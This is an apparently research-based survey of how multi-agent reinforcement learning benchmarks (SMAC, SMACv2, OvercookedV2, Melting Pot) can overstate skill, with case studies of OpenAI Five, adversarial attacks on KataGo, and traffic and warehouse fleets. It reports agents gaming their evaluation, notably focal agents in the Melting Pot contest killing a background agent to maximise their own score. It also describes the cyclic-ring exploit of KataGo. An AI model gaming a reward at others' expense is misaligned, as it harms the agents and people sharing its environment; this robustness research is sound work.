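A team can score well on a benchmark without having the skill the benchmark was designed to measure. Researchers can check for this by hiding information from the agents or changing their partners and seeing whether the score falls. These checks led to new versions of both SMAC and Overcooked.

### Winning StarCraft battles blind

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained StarCraft teams whose policies received only the current time step and the agent's index. Such *open-loop* policies can't react to anything that happens in the battle. The centralised parts of MAPPO and QMIX still had access to the full state during training. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary *closed-loop* policies, which also receive observations.

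| Result of the open-loop policies | Examples |
|---|---|
| As good as closed-loop (MAPPO) | two stalkers and three zealots on each side; three stalkers and five zealots on each side |
| Clearly worse, but with a high win rate (MAPPO) | 8 marines against 9; 27 marines against 30 |
| Failed with MAPPO, did well with QMIX | 2 colossi against 64 zerglings |
| Failed with both | 5 marines against 6; 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots; 6 zealots against 24 zerglings; three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots |

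Only the four battles in the last row, out of SMAC's fourteen, defeated the approach entirely.

This is possible because the battles hardly vary. If a battle has a fixed start and no randomness, a team that always acts the same way will observe the same thing at step 12 every time, so an agent's history hᵢ adds no information beyond the step number and the agent's index. An optimal policy can then be a list of commands, such as "at step 12, shoot enemy 3". SMAC comes close to this case because each scenario always starts with the same units in the same formation. Warehouse robots could work from such a list if they started in the same cells every morning and the orders always came in the same sequence.

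The open-loop policies may not have been completely blind, however, which makes the result a little less striking. SMAC only lets an agent attack targets within range, and Ellis and colleagues mention switching this filter off only in a later experiment. With the filter on, an agent that prefers enemy 3 and then enemy 4 will change targets when enemy 3 dies, even though it can't observe the death.

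In another test, the researchers tried to predict QMIX's estimate of the team's value from the time step alone. The typical error was less than 12% of the average value in every battle they examined except five marines against six. This is weaker evidence that observations don't matter, because an agent's choice depends on differences in value between actions. If shooting enemy 3 is worth 10.0 and shooting enemy 4 is worth 9.8, a prediction with a 5% error looks accurate but can't show which one to shoot.

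### New battles from the same generator

SMACv2, the benchmark that Ellis and colleagues built in response, fixes the race and number of units in each scenario but randomizes unit types and starting positions before each battle. According to the settings listed by Jeon and colleagues, each unit in a Terran team is a marine with probability 0.45, a marauder with probability 0.45, or a medivac, which heals other units, with probability 0.10. A team of five has 21 possible combinations, and the most common ones each occur in 18% of battles. Half the battles start with the two armies in mirrored positions, and half with the team surrounded. The enemy has the same types of unit, plus a few extra units in some scenarios. Open-loop policies failed in every SMACv2 scenario.

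A win rate on SMACv2 shows how well a team handles varied battles, but it doesn't measure robustness to a shift between training and test conditions. SMACv2 widens b₀, the Dec-POMDP's distribution over starting states, but uses the same b₀ for training and testing. Ellis and colleagues state that units are drawn with the same probabilities in both. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless describes SMACv2 as naturally creating a shift between training and test distributions.

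A real shift would be easy to create, because the software lets users define their own distributions. For example, an experimenter could train a team with the usual settings and then raise the probability of a medivac from 0.10 to 0.50. The share of battles in which the team has at least three medivacs would rise from 0.9% to 50%. Such teams would have appeared in training, but so rarely that the policy might never have learned to use them well.

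SMACv2 also keeps the game's built-in AI as the opponent. *SMAC-Hard*, which *MARPO* (2025) uses alongside the original benchmark, mixes scripted opponents and switches their strategies at random. This addresses the weakness Kim and colleagues found when teams trained against one script faced different ones.

### Scores in 2026

Ellis and colleagues described near-perfect scores on most SMAC maps in 2022, and scores on the harder maps have since reached similar levels. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports win rates of 100% on three maps and 98.4%, 99.2% and 89.4% on three others. Those last three are among the four maps on which the open-loop policies failed.

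Scores on SMACv2 are lower. The table shows win rates in per cent from *MAGIC* (2026), averaged over five training runs.

| Method | SMAC: 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | SMAC: 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | SMAC: 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | SMACv2: 5 Protoss units on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.4 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 36.8 |
| MAPPO | 94.1 | 54.8 | 71.2 | 47.5 |
| MAGIC | 97.8 | 83.4 | 85.2 | 66.5 |

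Training length greatly affects win rates. In *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026), QMIX won 26% and MAPPO 18% of the same Protoss battles after about 3 million training steps. Ellis and colleagues trained for 10 million. With ten Terran units against eleven, QMIX won 5% after 1.6 million steps and MAPPO won 1% after 2.3 million.

New methods don't always raise win rates. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method achieves slightly higher returns than QMIX on SMACv2 but comparable win rates.

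Some randomly drawn battles may be unwinnable, for example when a weak team starts surrounded, so the highest achievable win rate may be below 100%. It is therefore unclear how much a win rate of 66.5% could be improved.

### Noisy observations

SMACv2's standard scenarios vary how episodes start but have no sensor noise. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduces MessySMAC, a version of SMAC with adjustable amounts of both.

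Phan and colleagues argue that the lack of noise in SMAC has hidden a weakness of many CTDE methods, which learn the team's value from the true state. They illustrate the weakness with a classic problem in which two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Listening loses 1 point per agent and gives the correct side 85% of the time. The agents earn 20 points if they open the safe door together and lose 50 if they open the tiger's door together.

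Suppose the tiger is on the right, and after listening once, one agent has heard it on the left and the other on the right. Given the true state, opening the left door is worth 20. But given only what the agents have heard, both sides are equally likely, so opening either door is worth (20 − 50)/2 = −15 on average. Listening again loses only 2. Values learned from the true state would therefore make the agents more likely to open a door too soon.

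Phan and colleagues propose a method that replaces the true state with a summary of the agents' memories. It was competitive with existing methods on SMAC and better on MessySMAC, so tests on SMAC alone would have given little reason to prefer it.

*HyPOLE* (2026) also uses both benchmarks. As with SMACv2, a high score on MessySMAC shows robustness to a shift only if the test noise differs from the training noise. The noise is adjustable, so an experimenter can train a team at one level and test it at several others.

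### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

Separately trained Overcooked cooks may fail together because their conventions are incompatible, or because an unfamiliar partner leads them into situations that never came up in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations with a simple game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, odd for one animal and even for the other, and Bob has to guess the animal. Bob can always guess correctly from the bulb, whichever button Alice presses. Yet Bobs trained with a single Alice failed with other Alices, because they had learned only the bulbs for their own partner's favourite buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was always right.

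To test the same idea in the original kitchens, the researchers trained ten pairs of cooks separately. At ten points during training, they let cooks from different pairs play together and saved every tenth state. Each pair then continued to train on its own, starting episodes from randomly chosen saved states. So the cooks encountered situations that other partners had created, but never trained with those partners. The table compares these pairs with ordinary pairs. Each cell gives the score with the training partner, then the average score in cross-play.

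| Kitchen | Ordinary training | Training from saved states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents with ordinary training already worked well with partners they had not trained with, so a high cross-play score there does not show that a new method helps. In the other three, training from saved states raised cross-play scores by 55 to 102 points.

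Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the failures and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The cross-play results support the first claim, but the researchers overstate the improvement when they write that the gap nearly closes in every kitchen. In Coordination Ring, the gap between the two scores shrinks only from 118 to 71 points, because the cooks also improved with their own partners. The saved states also came from the same ten pairs that supplied the test partners. A partner from another laboratory might create different situations and produce a smaller gain.

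In their review of adaptability, Hu and colleagues name Overcooked as a prominent benchmark for cooperation with unfamiliar partners. They also recommend that such benchmarks have several workable conventions and limit what agents can observe. The original Overcooked kitchens meet neither condition well. Both cooks see everything, and Gessler and colleagues found few alternative conventions in most of the layouts.

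OvercookedV2 hides the recipe from one cook. In *grounded coordination* kitchens, the other cook can give up some reward to reveal it by pressing a button. In *test-time protocol* kitchens there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to work out a code together. In *demo cook* kitchens, the cook who can't see the recipe can infer it only from what the partner puts in the pot. Each cell again shows the score with the training partner and in cross-play.

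| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play from saved states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

Familiarity with more states still helps, especially in the demo kitchen, but it doesn't solve the problem. The cross-play scores matter more here than the gap between the two scores. In the demo kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play has the smallest gap but the worst cross-play score, because its cooks achieve very little with any partner.

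### Melting Pot's held-out populations

Melting Pot, by contrast, tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train a *focal population* in a game, then test some of its agents in the same game with a *background population* they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 such test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) sets out the principle of always measuring generalisation, because agents can otherwise seem to improve when they are only becoming more specialised to each other.

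In a game called Clean Up, for example, players earn points by picking apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river. One type of background agent cleans only when others do. Focal agents outnumber background agents in *resident* scenarios and are outnumbered by them in *visitor* scenarios. A focal population in which some agents always clean and others always pick may do well on its own, but a single picker placed among background agents that wait for someone else to clean will find few apples.

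A contest in 2023 used four of the games. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report three phases:

| Phase | Test scenarios | Episodes per submission | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | all 51 held-out ones | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Eight teams beat the baseline in each phase, but this doesn't establish that development scores carried over to unfamiliar partners. The counts don't show whether they were the same eight teams, or whether the leader in development also led at the end. The final test was also easier than it sounds. Teams had ten days to adjust their agents using scores from 12 of the 51 scenarios, and the organisers suspect that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended.

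The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each game, refined by watching how they performed. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. Ranking by the focal agents' own returns also rewarded behaviour that the organisers didn't want. In one scenario, two focal agents killed the only background agent and shared its territory. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that separate rankings for each game and a measure of the other agents' welfare would have made such strategies less successful.

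In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results with a statistical model that compares each entry's scores with the cooperative skills each scenario demands. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. These findings depend on the labels for each scenario's demands, which the researchers want to refine.

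Not every "Melting Pot" score comes from tests with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports testing agents only in the original games, not in the held-out scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents the successor to the Melting Pot contest, which tests language-model agents alongside unfamiliar partners.

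### A five-part description of a test

In their review, Hu and colleagues propose that researchers specify five things about any test of adaptability. The table applies their protocol to a common kind of StarCraft test and to a cleaner alternative.

| Element | Common test | Cleaner test |
|---|---|---|
| Source condition | 5 marines against 6 | 5 marines against 6 |
| Target condition | 8 marines against 9 | 10 against 12, 15 against 18 and 20 against 24 |
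| Controlled shift | team size and force ratio together | team size only |
| Allowed adaptation | often left unstated | none (zero-shot reuse) |
| Diagnostic measure | one win rate | loss at each size, compared with a team trained at that size |

The common test changes both the team size and the balance of forces. The team grows from five to eight, and the ratio of allies to enemies rises from 5/6 (0.83) to 8/9 (0.89), which makes the battle more even. If the win rate stays at 70%, the policy may have coped well with the new size, or coordination may have worsened while the battle became easier.

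The force ratio can greatly affect who wins. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, ten marines usually won a battle, but nearly always lost when the enemy had one extra unit. Lanchester's square law, a classical model of combat, helps to explain why small differences matter. In this model, if every unit can shoot, an army's strength grows with the square of its size. Five marines then have 25/36 = 69% of the strength of six, and eight have 64/81 = 79% of the strength of nine. Ten marines also have 69% of the strength of twelve, because keeping the force ratio constant keeps the balance of strength constant.

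Real battles don't follow the law exactly, because in a large army some marines will be stuck behind others and unable to shoot. The cleaner test therefore also needs a reference team trained at each target size. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Battle | Frozen policy from 5 against 6 | Team trained at this size | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 10 against 12 | 60% | 78% | 23% |
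| 15 against 18 | 36% | 72% | 50% |
| 20 against 24 | 14% | 70% | 80% |

Plotting the last column against team size gives a *degradation curve*. In this invented example, the frozen policy's win rate falls by 66 points between the smallest and the largest battle. Ten of those points reflect the harder battle, since the reference teams' win rate also falls, from 80% to 70%. The other 56 come from reusing the old policy. The curve also shows where reuse stops being worthwhile, which a test at a single target size can't show. To measure the effect of force ratio, the experimenter would keep the team at ten and vary only the number of enemies. In either test, every method must be allowed the same adaptation.

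### Why fixed benchmarks remain useful

A degradation curve takes many training runs. With five runs per team, the example above needs 20 for one method, while a win rate on a single map needs 5. A researcher can test ten ideas on a fixed map with the runs needed for two and a half curves. Li and colleagues also found that the win rate correlates with performance under noise and faults.

Fixed tasks can also isolate one difficulty. Three stalkers can beat five zealots only by *kiting*, which means retreating from the pursuing enemy while shooting from a distance. Six zealots can beat 24 zerglings only by blocking a narrow corridor so that the enemy can't surround them. A team that wins most battles but fails on one of these maps probably lacks the skill it requires. Even where an open-loop policy can win, the learning algorithm has to discover a difficult sequence of joint actions, so success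 is some evidence that it can search well.

Standard benchmarks also make results easier to compare, though the comparisons are less reliable than they seem. For six hydralisks against eight zealots, *MAGIC* reports a QMIX win rate of 58.6%, while *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports 12.8%. The map is the same, so the difference must come from the code, the settings or the amount of training. With randomly generated tasks, it would be harder to rule out a difference in the tasks.

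A benchmark can also be too short to distinguish between two methods. In the study by Tomilin and colleagues, ten kitchens were too few to separate EWC from Online EWC. Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks, because a flaw in one can mislead a whole field if everyone relies on it.

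## Evidence from long-running, public and physical systems

In the experiments above, researchers chose what would change and when. Outside the laboratory, a publisher rewrites a game's rules, strangers look for weaknesses, and traffic varies from day to day. Few published studies report how learned systems perform under such conditions. The best-documented cases are a team of agents playing a video game, a Go program and a fleet of cars on a highway. None shows what happens when a jointly trained team gains or loses members. The video game team always had five players, the Go program plays alone, and the cars' controllers were trained with single-agent learning.

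### Ten months of learning in a changing game

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which played all five heroes on a team with copies of one network trained with PPO. Each copy had its own memory and an input that identified its hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map, so the five agents observed almost the same things and avoided much of the difficulty that warehouse robots face when each has only its own view.

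Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, the game's publisher released new versions with different items, abilities and maps, and the developers kept extending what the agents could observe and do. Major changes came about every two weeks. Training a new agent took about two months even at the end of the project, so the developers could not start again after each change. Instead, they converted the old network into one that fitted the new game and continued training, a procedure they called *surgery*.

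Suppose part of the network computes y = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂, and the developers add a third input, the number of seconds until a bonus appears. With x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, y is 1. If the new input is 30 and its weight starts at a random value such as 0.1, y jumps to 4 and disturbs everything that depends on it. Surgery sets the new weight to zero:

new weights = [W 0], where W contains the old weights.

The network then acts exactly as before. Training can still move the new weight away from zero if the information is useful, because the input isn't zero.

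Other changes needed other tools:

- To add units inside the network, the developers gave them random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The new units differed from each other from the start but had no effect until training gave them one.
- Doubling the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units was harder, because memory units feed back into themselves. The developers used small random weights, as large as they could make them without noticeably reducing the agent's skill.
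- They introduced many new actions and rules gradually, starting with 0% of training games and working up to 100%. When they once handed over the decision to buy a dead hero back into the game all at once, the agents made it badly. They then adapted their whole strategy to games in which everyone made it badly.
- After each operation, the software played games for several hours before it changed any parameters.

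Removing inputs was mostly impossible without changing the agent's behaviour, so the network kept some obsolete ones, set to constant values.

A warehouse operator could also use surgery to add inputs for a fifth robot, but this would be less safe than in Dota 2, where ignoring a new timer for a while does little harm. The new inputs would start with weights of zero, so the four old robots would behave as if the fifth weren't there, and might drive into it until training changed the weights. Surgery preserves the old behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour is still acceptable in the new condition.

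### How well the carried-over agent played

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions two games to none, eight days after its developers had moved it to a new version of the game. A few days later, the developers opened it to the public for four days to find out whether unusual play could exploit it. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. This figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, which Berner and colleagues counted as wins. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

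The restrictions on play matter more. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which allows 19,448 combinations of ten different heroes, compared with about 90 trillion from the full set. The developers also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and they wrote rules by hand to decide which items to buy. The public results therefore show that the team coped with thousands of unfamiliar opponents in a restricted version of the game, but not how it would have played with an unfamiliar hero.

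Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. Repeat wins could mean that a team found an exploit it could reuse, or just that a strong team played many games.

To check how much time and computation surgery had saved, the developers trained a second agent, *Rerun*, from scratch in the final version of the game. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of games against its final version. The agent that had adapted through ten months of changes was therefore much weaker than the one trained only under the final conditions. One possible reason is that networks learn less well after long training, as they did in the kitchen experiments of Tomilin and colleagues. But Rerun also used training settings that the developers had worked out during the first run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surgery. A cleaner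 test would use the same settings for both agents and change the game during training for only one of them.

Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training 20 times would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this a naive comparison, because the developers would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. OpenAI Five used about as much computation as five Reruns. Surgery therefore looks worthwhile for a system that changes every two weeks, but less so for a warehouse that changes once a year.

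The published record of individual changes lists only successful surgeries. It omits those that the developers reversed after training failed, although they mention many unsuccessful attempts. The published skill curve also rates every earlier agent in the final version of the game, which Berner and colleagues acknowledge is unfair to the early ones. The curve can't show how far performance fell when a new version arrived, or how long recovery took. Measuring that would have required running the old agent, unchanged, in both versions.

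### A superhuman Go program and trained attackers

Members of the public had four days to find a weakness in OpenAI Five by playing it. A more demanding test is to train an opponent for the purpose. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it also searches through possible continuations, and the number of positions it explores is its number of *visits*. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play, by the estimate of Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

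The attacker started from random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. It could query each copy's network to predict replies but had no access to the parameters.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the protected program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This attacker learned the *cyclic attack*, in which it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until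 one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Even with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker wins only by exploiting a specific blind spot, and is otherwise weak enough that human amateurs beat it easily.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs. The published demonstration is by an expert, so it doesn't establish that weak players can copy the attack. Amateurs have shown that they can defend against it.

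### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker lost all 50 games against a KataGo that used just 32 visits. But after the attacker was trained further, by about half as much as its original training, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

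Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches, with a transformer. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research on the website of FAR.AI, the research institute behind it.

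| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
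| Nine rounds against attackers | cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid it. The attackers trained for different lengths of time, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the defences. For example, KataGo did not necessarily get worse between December 2023 and May 2024, since the later attacker may have been better.

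The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, a separately trained attacker almost never won at 4,096 visits, where the original attack had nearly always won. Known attacks also quickly became harmless. But every defended program lost to some new attacker, usually one trained with only a fraction of the computation used to train the program. Most of these attackers rediscovered the ring in a slightly different shape, so training on some rings did not teach KataGo to recognise rings in general.

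Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so self-play itself may be the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the strange positions that an attacker creates, much as Hanabi agents trained in self-play never encounter another team's conventions. Both research groups suggest training with a population of different opponents. No one has yet tested a Go program trained that way against an equally strong attack, so the self-play explanation remains a hypothesis.

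It is unclear how well KataGo's current defences work. KataGo now has new transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis and fewer misread fights. That is a vendor's claim about ordinary play, and there appears to be no published test of the attacks on these networks. The leading professional Shin Jinseo beat KataGo 2–1 in a 2026 match, but this isn't evidence about the defences either, since Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he had a two-stone handicap and a time advantage to even the chances.

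The Go results are also a reason to give less weight to OpenAI Five's public games. KataGo came out in 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attack. Four days of public play would have been very unlikely to expose a comparable weakness in OpenAI Five. Its 99% win rate against people trying to win is evidence that it was robust to ordinary variety in opponents, but only weak evidence that it was robust to a determined attacker.

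### Learned speed control on a highway

On a busy highway, one driver who brakes slightly too hard can start a stop-and-go wave that travels back through the cars behind. A car that keeps a steadier speed can weaken the wave. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained speed controllers in a one-lane simulation that replays recorded drives from the I-24 highway in Tennessee. The controllers receive the speed and distance of the car in front, plus information about traffic further ahead. When they controlled 4% of vehicles, simulated fuel savings exceeded 15% on recordings with many waves. The controllers still worked when the researchers added lane changes or removed the information about traffic further ahead.

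The road trial followed, with about 100 vehicles. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) calls it the largest test of its kind as of 2023 and describes the method as single-agent reinforcement learning scaled up to the fleet. The controllers therefore did not learn as a team, and the trial was closer to running many copies of one trained policy. It is still relevant to changes in team size, because each copy drives in traffic that the other copies have altered.

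*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of the Berkeley team's own account, reports that 100 cars ran under learned control and that energy use around them fell by 15–20%. The whole test fleet was also 100 cars, so it is safest to treat that figure as an upper limit on the number of learned controllers on the road at once. The savings are hard to attribute to the controlled cars because nobody can replay the same morning without them. In simulation, the researchers can run one recording with and without the controller, but on the road, demand, weather and accidents differ from day to day. Comparing drivers near the controlled cars with drivers elsewhere at the same hour removes the weather as an explanation, but the two groups may still differ in lane or position along the road.

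The agreement between the simulated and reported savings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated figure applies to recordings with many traffic waves and 4% of vehicles controlled. A hundred cars make up 4% of traffic only if there are about 2,500 vehicles on that stretch of road. To measure how the benefit depends on the number of controlled cars, the team would need to send out 25, 50 and 100 cars on randomly chosen days.

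### Robots in warehouses

Large robot fleets run in real warehouses, but the best-described recent one doesn't use learned policies. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) covers an industrial site where 100 robots of different types completed about 30,000 tasks. A planning program computes and updates their routes every ten seconds. The robots averaged more than 100 tasks each per day, so the monitored period lasted at most about three days. The reported totals show that the fleet worked under real congestion and temporary blockages. They don't include a comparison before and after a change in fleet size, and even that comparison wouldn't be evidence about learned policies.

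Learned coordination at this scale is still mostly tested in simulation. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) tests teams of 20 to 100 simulated robots when some messages are lost. The two comparison methods were trained separately for each team size and level of message loss, so their results at 100 robots don't show how a team trained with 20 would cope with 80 more.

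Physical tests of learned teams tend to be small. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) includes a warehouse task, shown in simulation and on real robots, in which four robots, two of each colour, collect and deliver packages of their own colour. Moving from simulation to real robots changes the dynamics and the sensors, but the listed team size is still four. A *barrier function*, a hand-designed safety filter, also corrects commands before robots get too close to each other, and the training reward gives collisions a weight of zero. If the real robots avoid each other, the filter is probably a large part of the reason. Testing the same policy in simulation with the filter switched off would show how much it contributes there.

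These cases don't cover drone teams or traffic signals, where better records may exist.

### Why field records rarely settle the question

Part of the reason is that operators avoid the changes that would provide evidence. *Late Autumn* (2026) reports that warehouses differ in layout and fleet size, but each one keeps the same layout and largely the same processes every day. It also reports that a new planning rule reaches the physical robots only after an engineer understands and trusts it. Comparing sites can't replace observing a change within one site, because a warehouse with twice as many robots usually also has different aisles, orders and staff.

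Selective publication also biases the evidence. A company has little reason to release the logs if its fleet jammed after an expansion, but it can advertise a fleet that kept working. The public record could therefore consist mostly of successes even if failures were common. Even OpenAI's developers, who were unusually open in reporting that Rerun beat their champion, left the failed surgeries off their list.

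An operator can compare two policies fairly in a single warehouse, but needs many days of data. Suppose the operator wants to know whether a policy trained with 100 robots performs worse with 90 robots than a policy trained with 90. Each morning, the operator sends out 90 robots and tosses a coin to decide which policy they run. This prevents busy days or staff shortages from systematically favouring either policy. If output varies by 5% from day to day (one standard deviation) and the true difference is 3%, the operator needs about 44 days with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Three days of data could reveal a collapse in output, but not a 3% loss.
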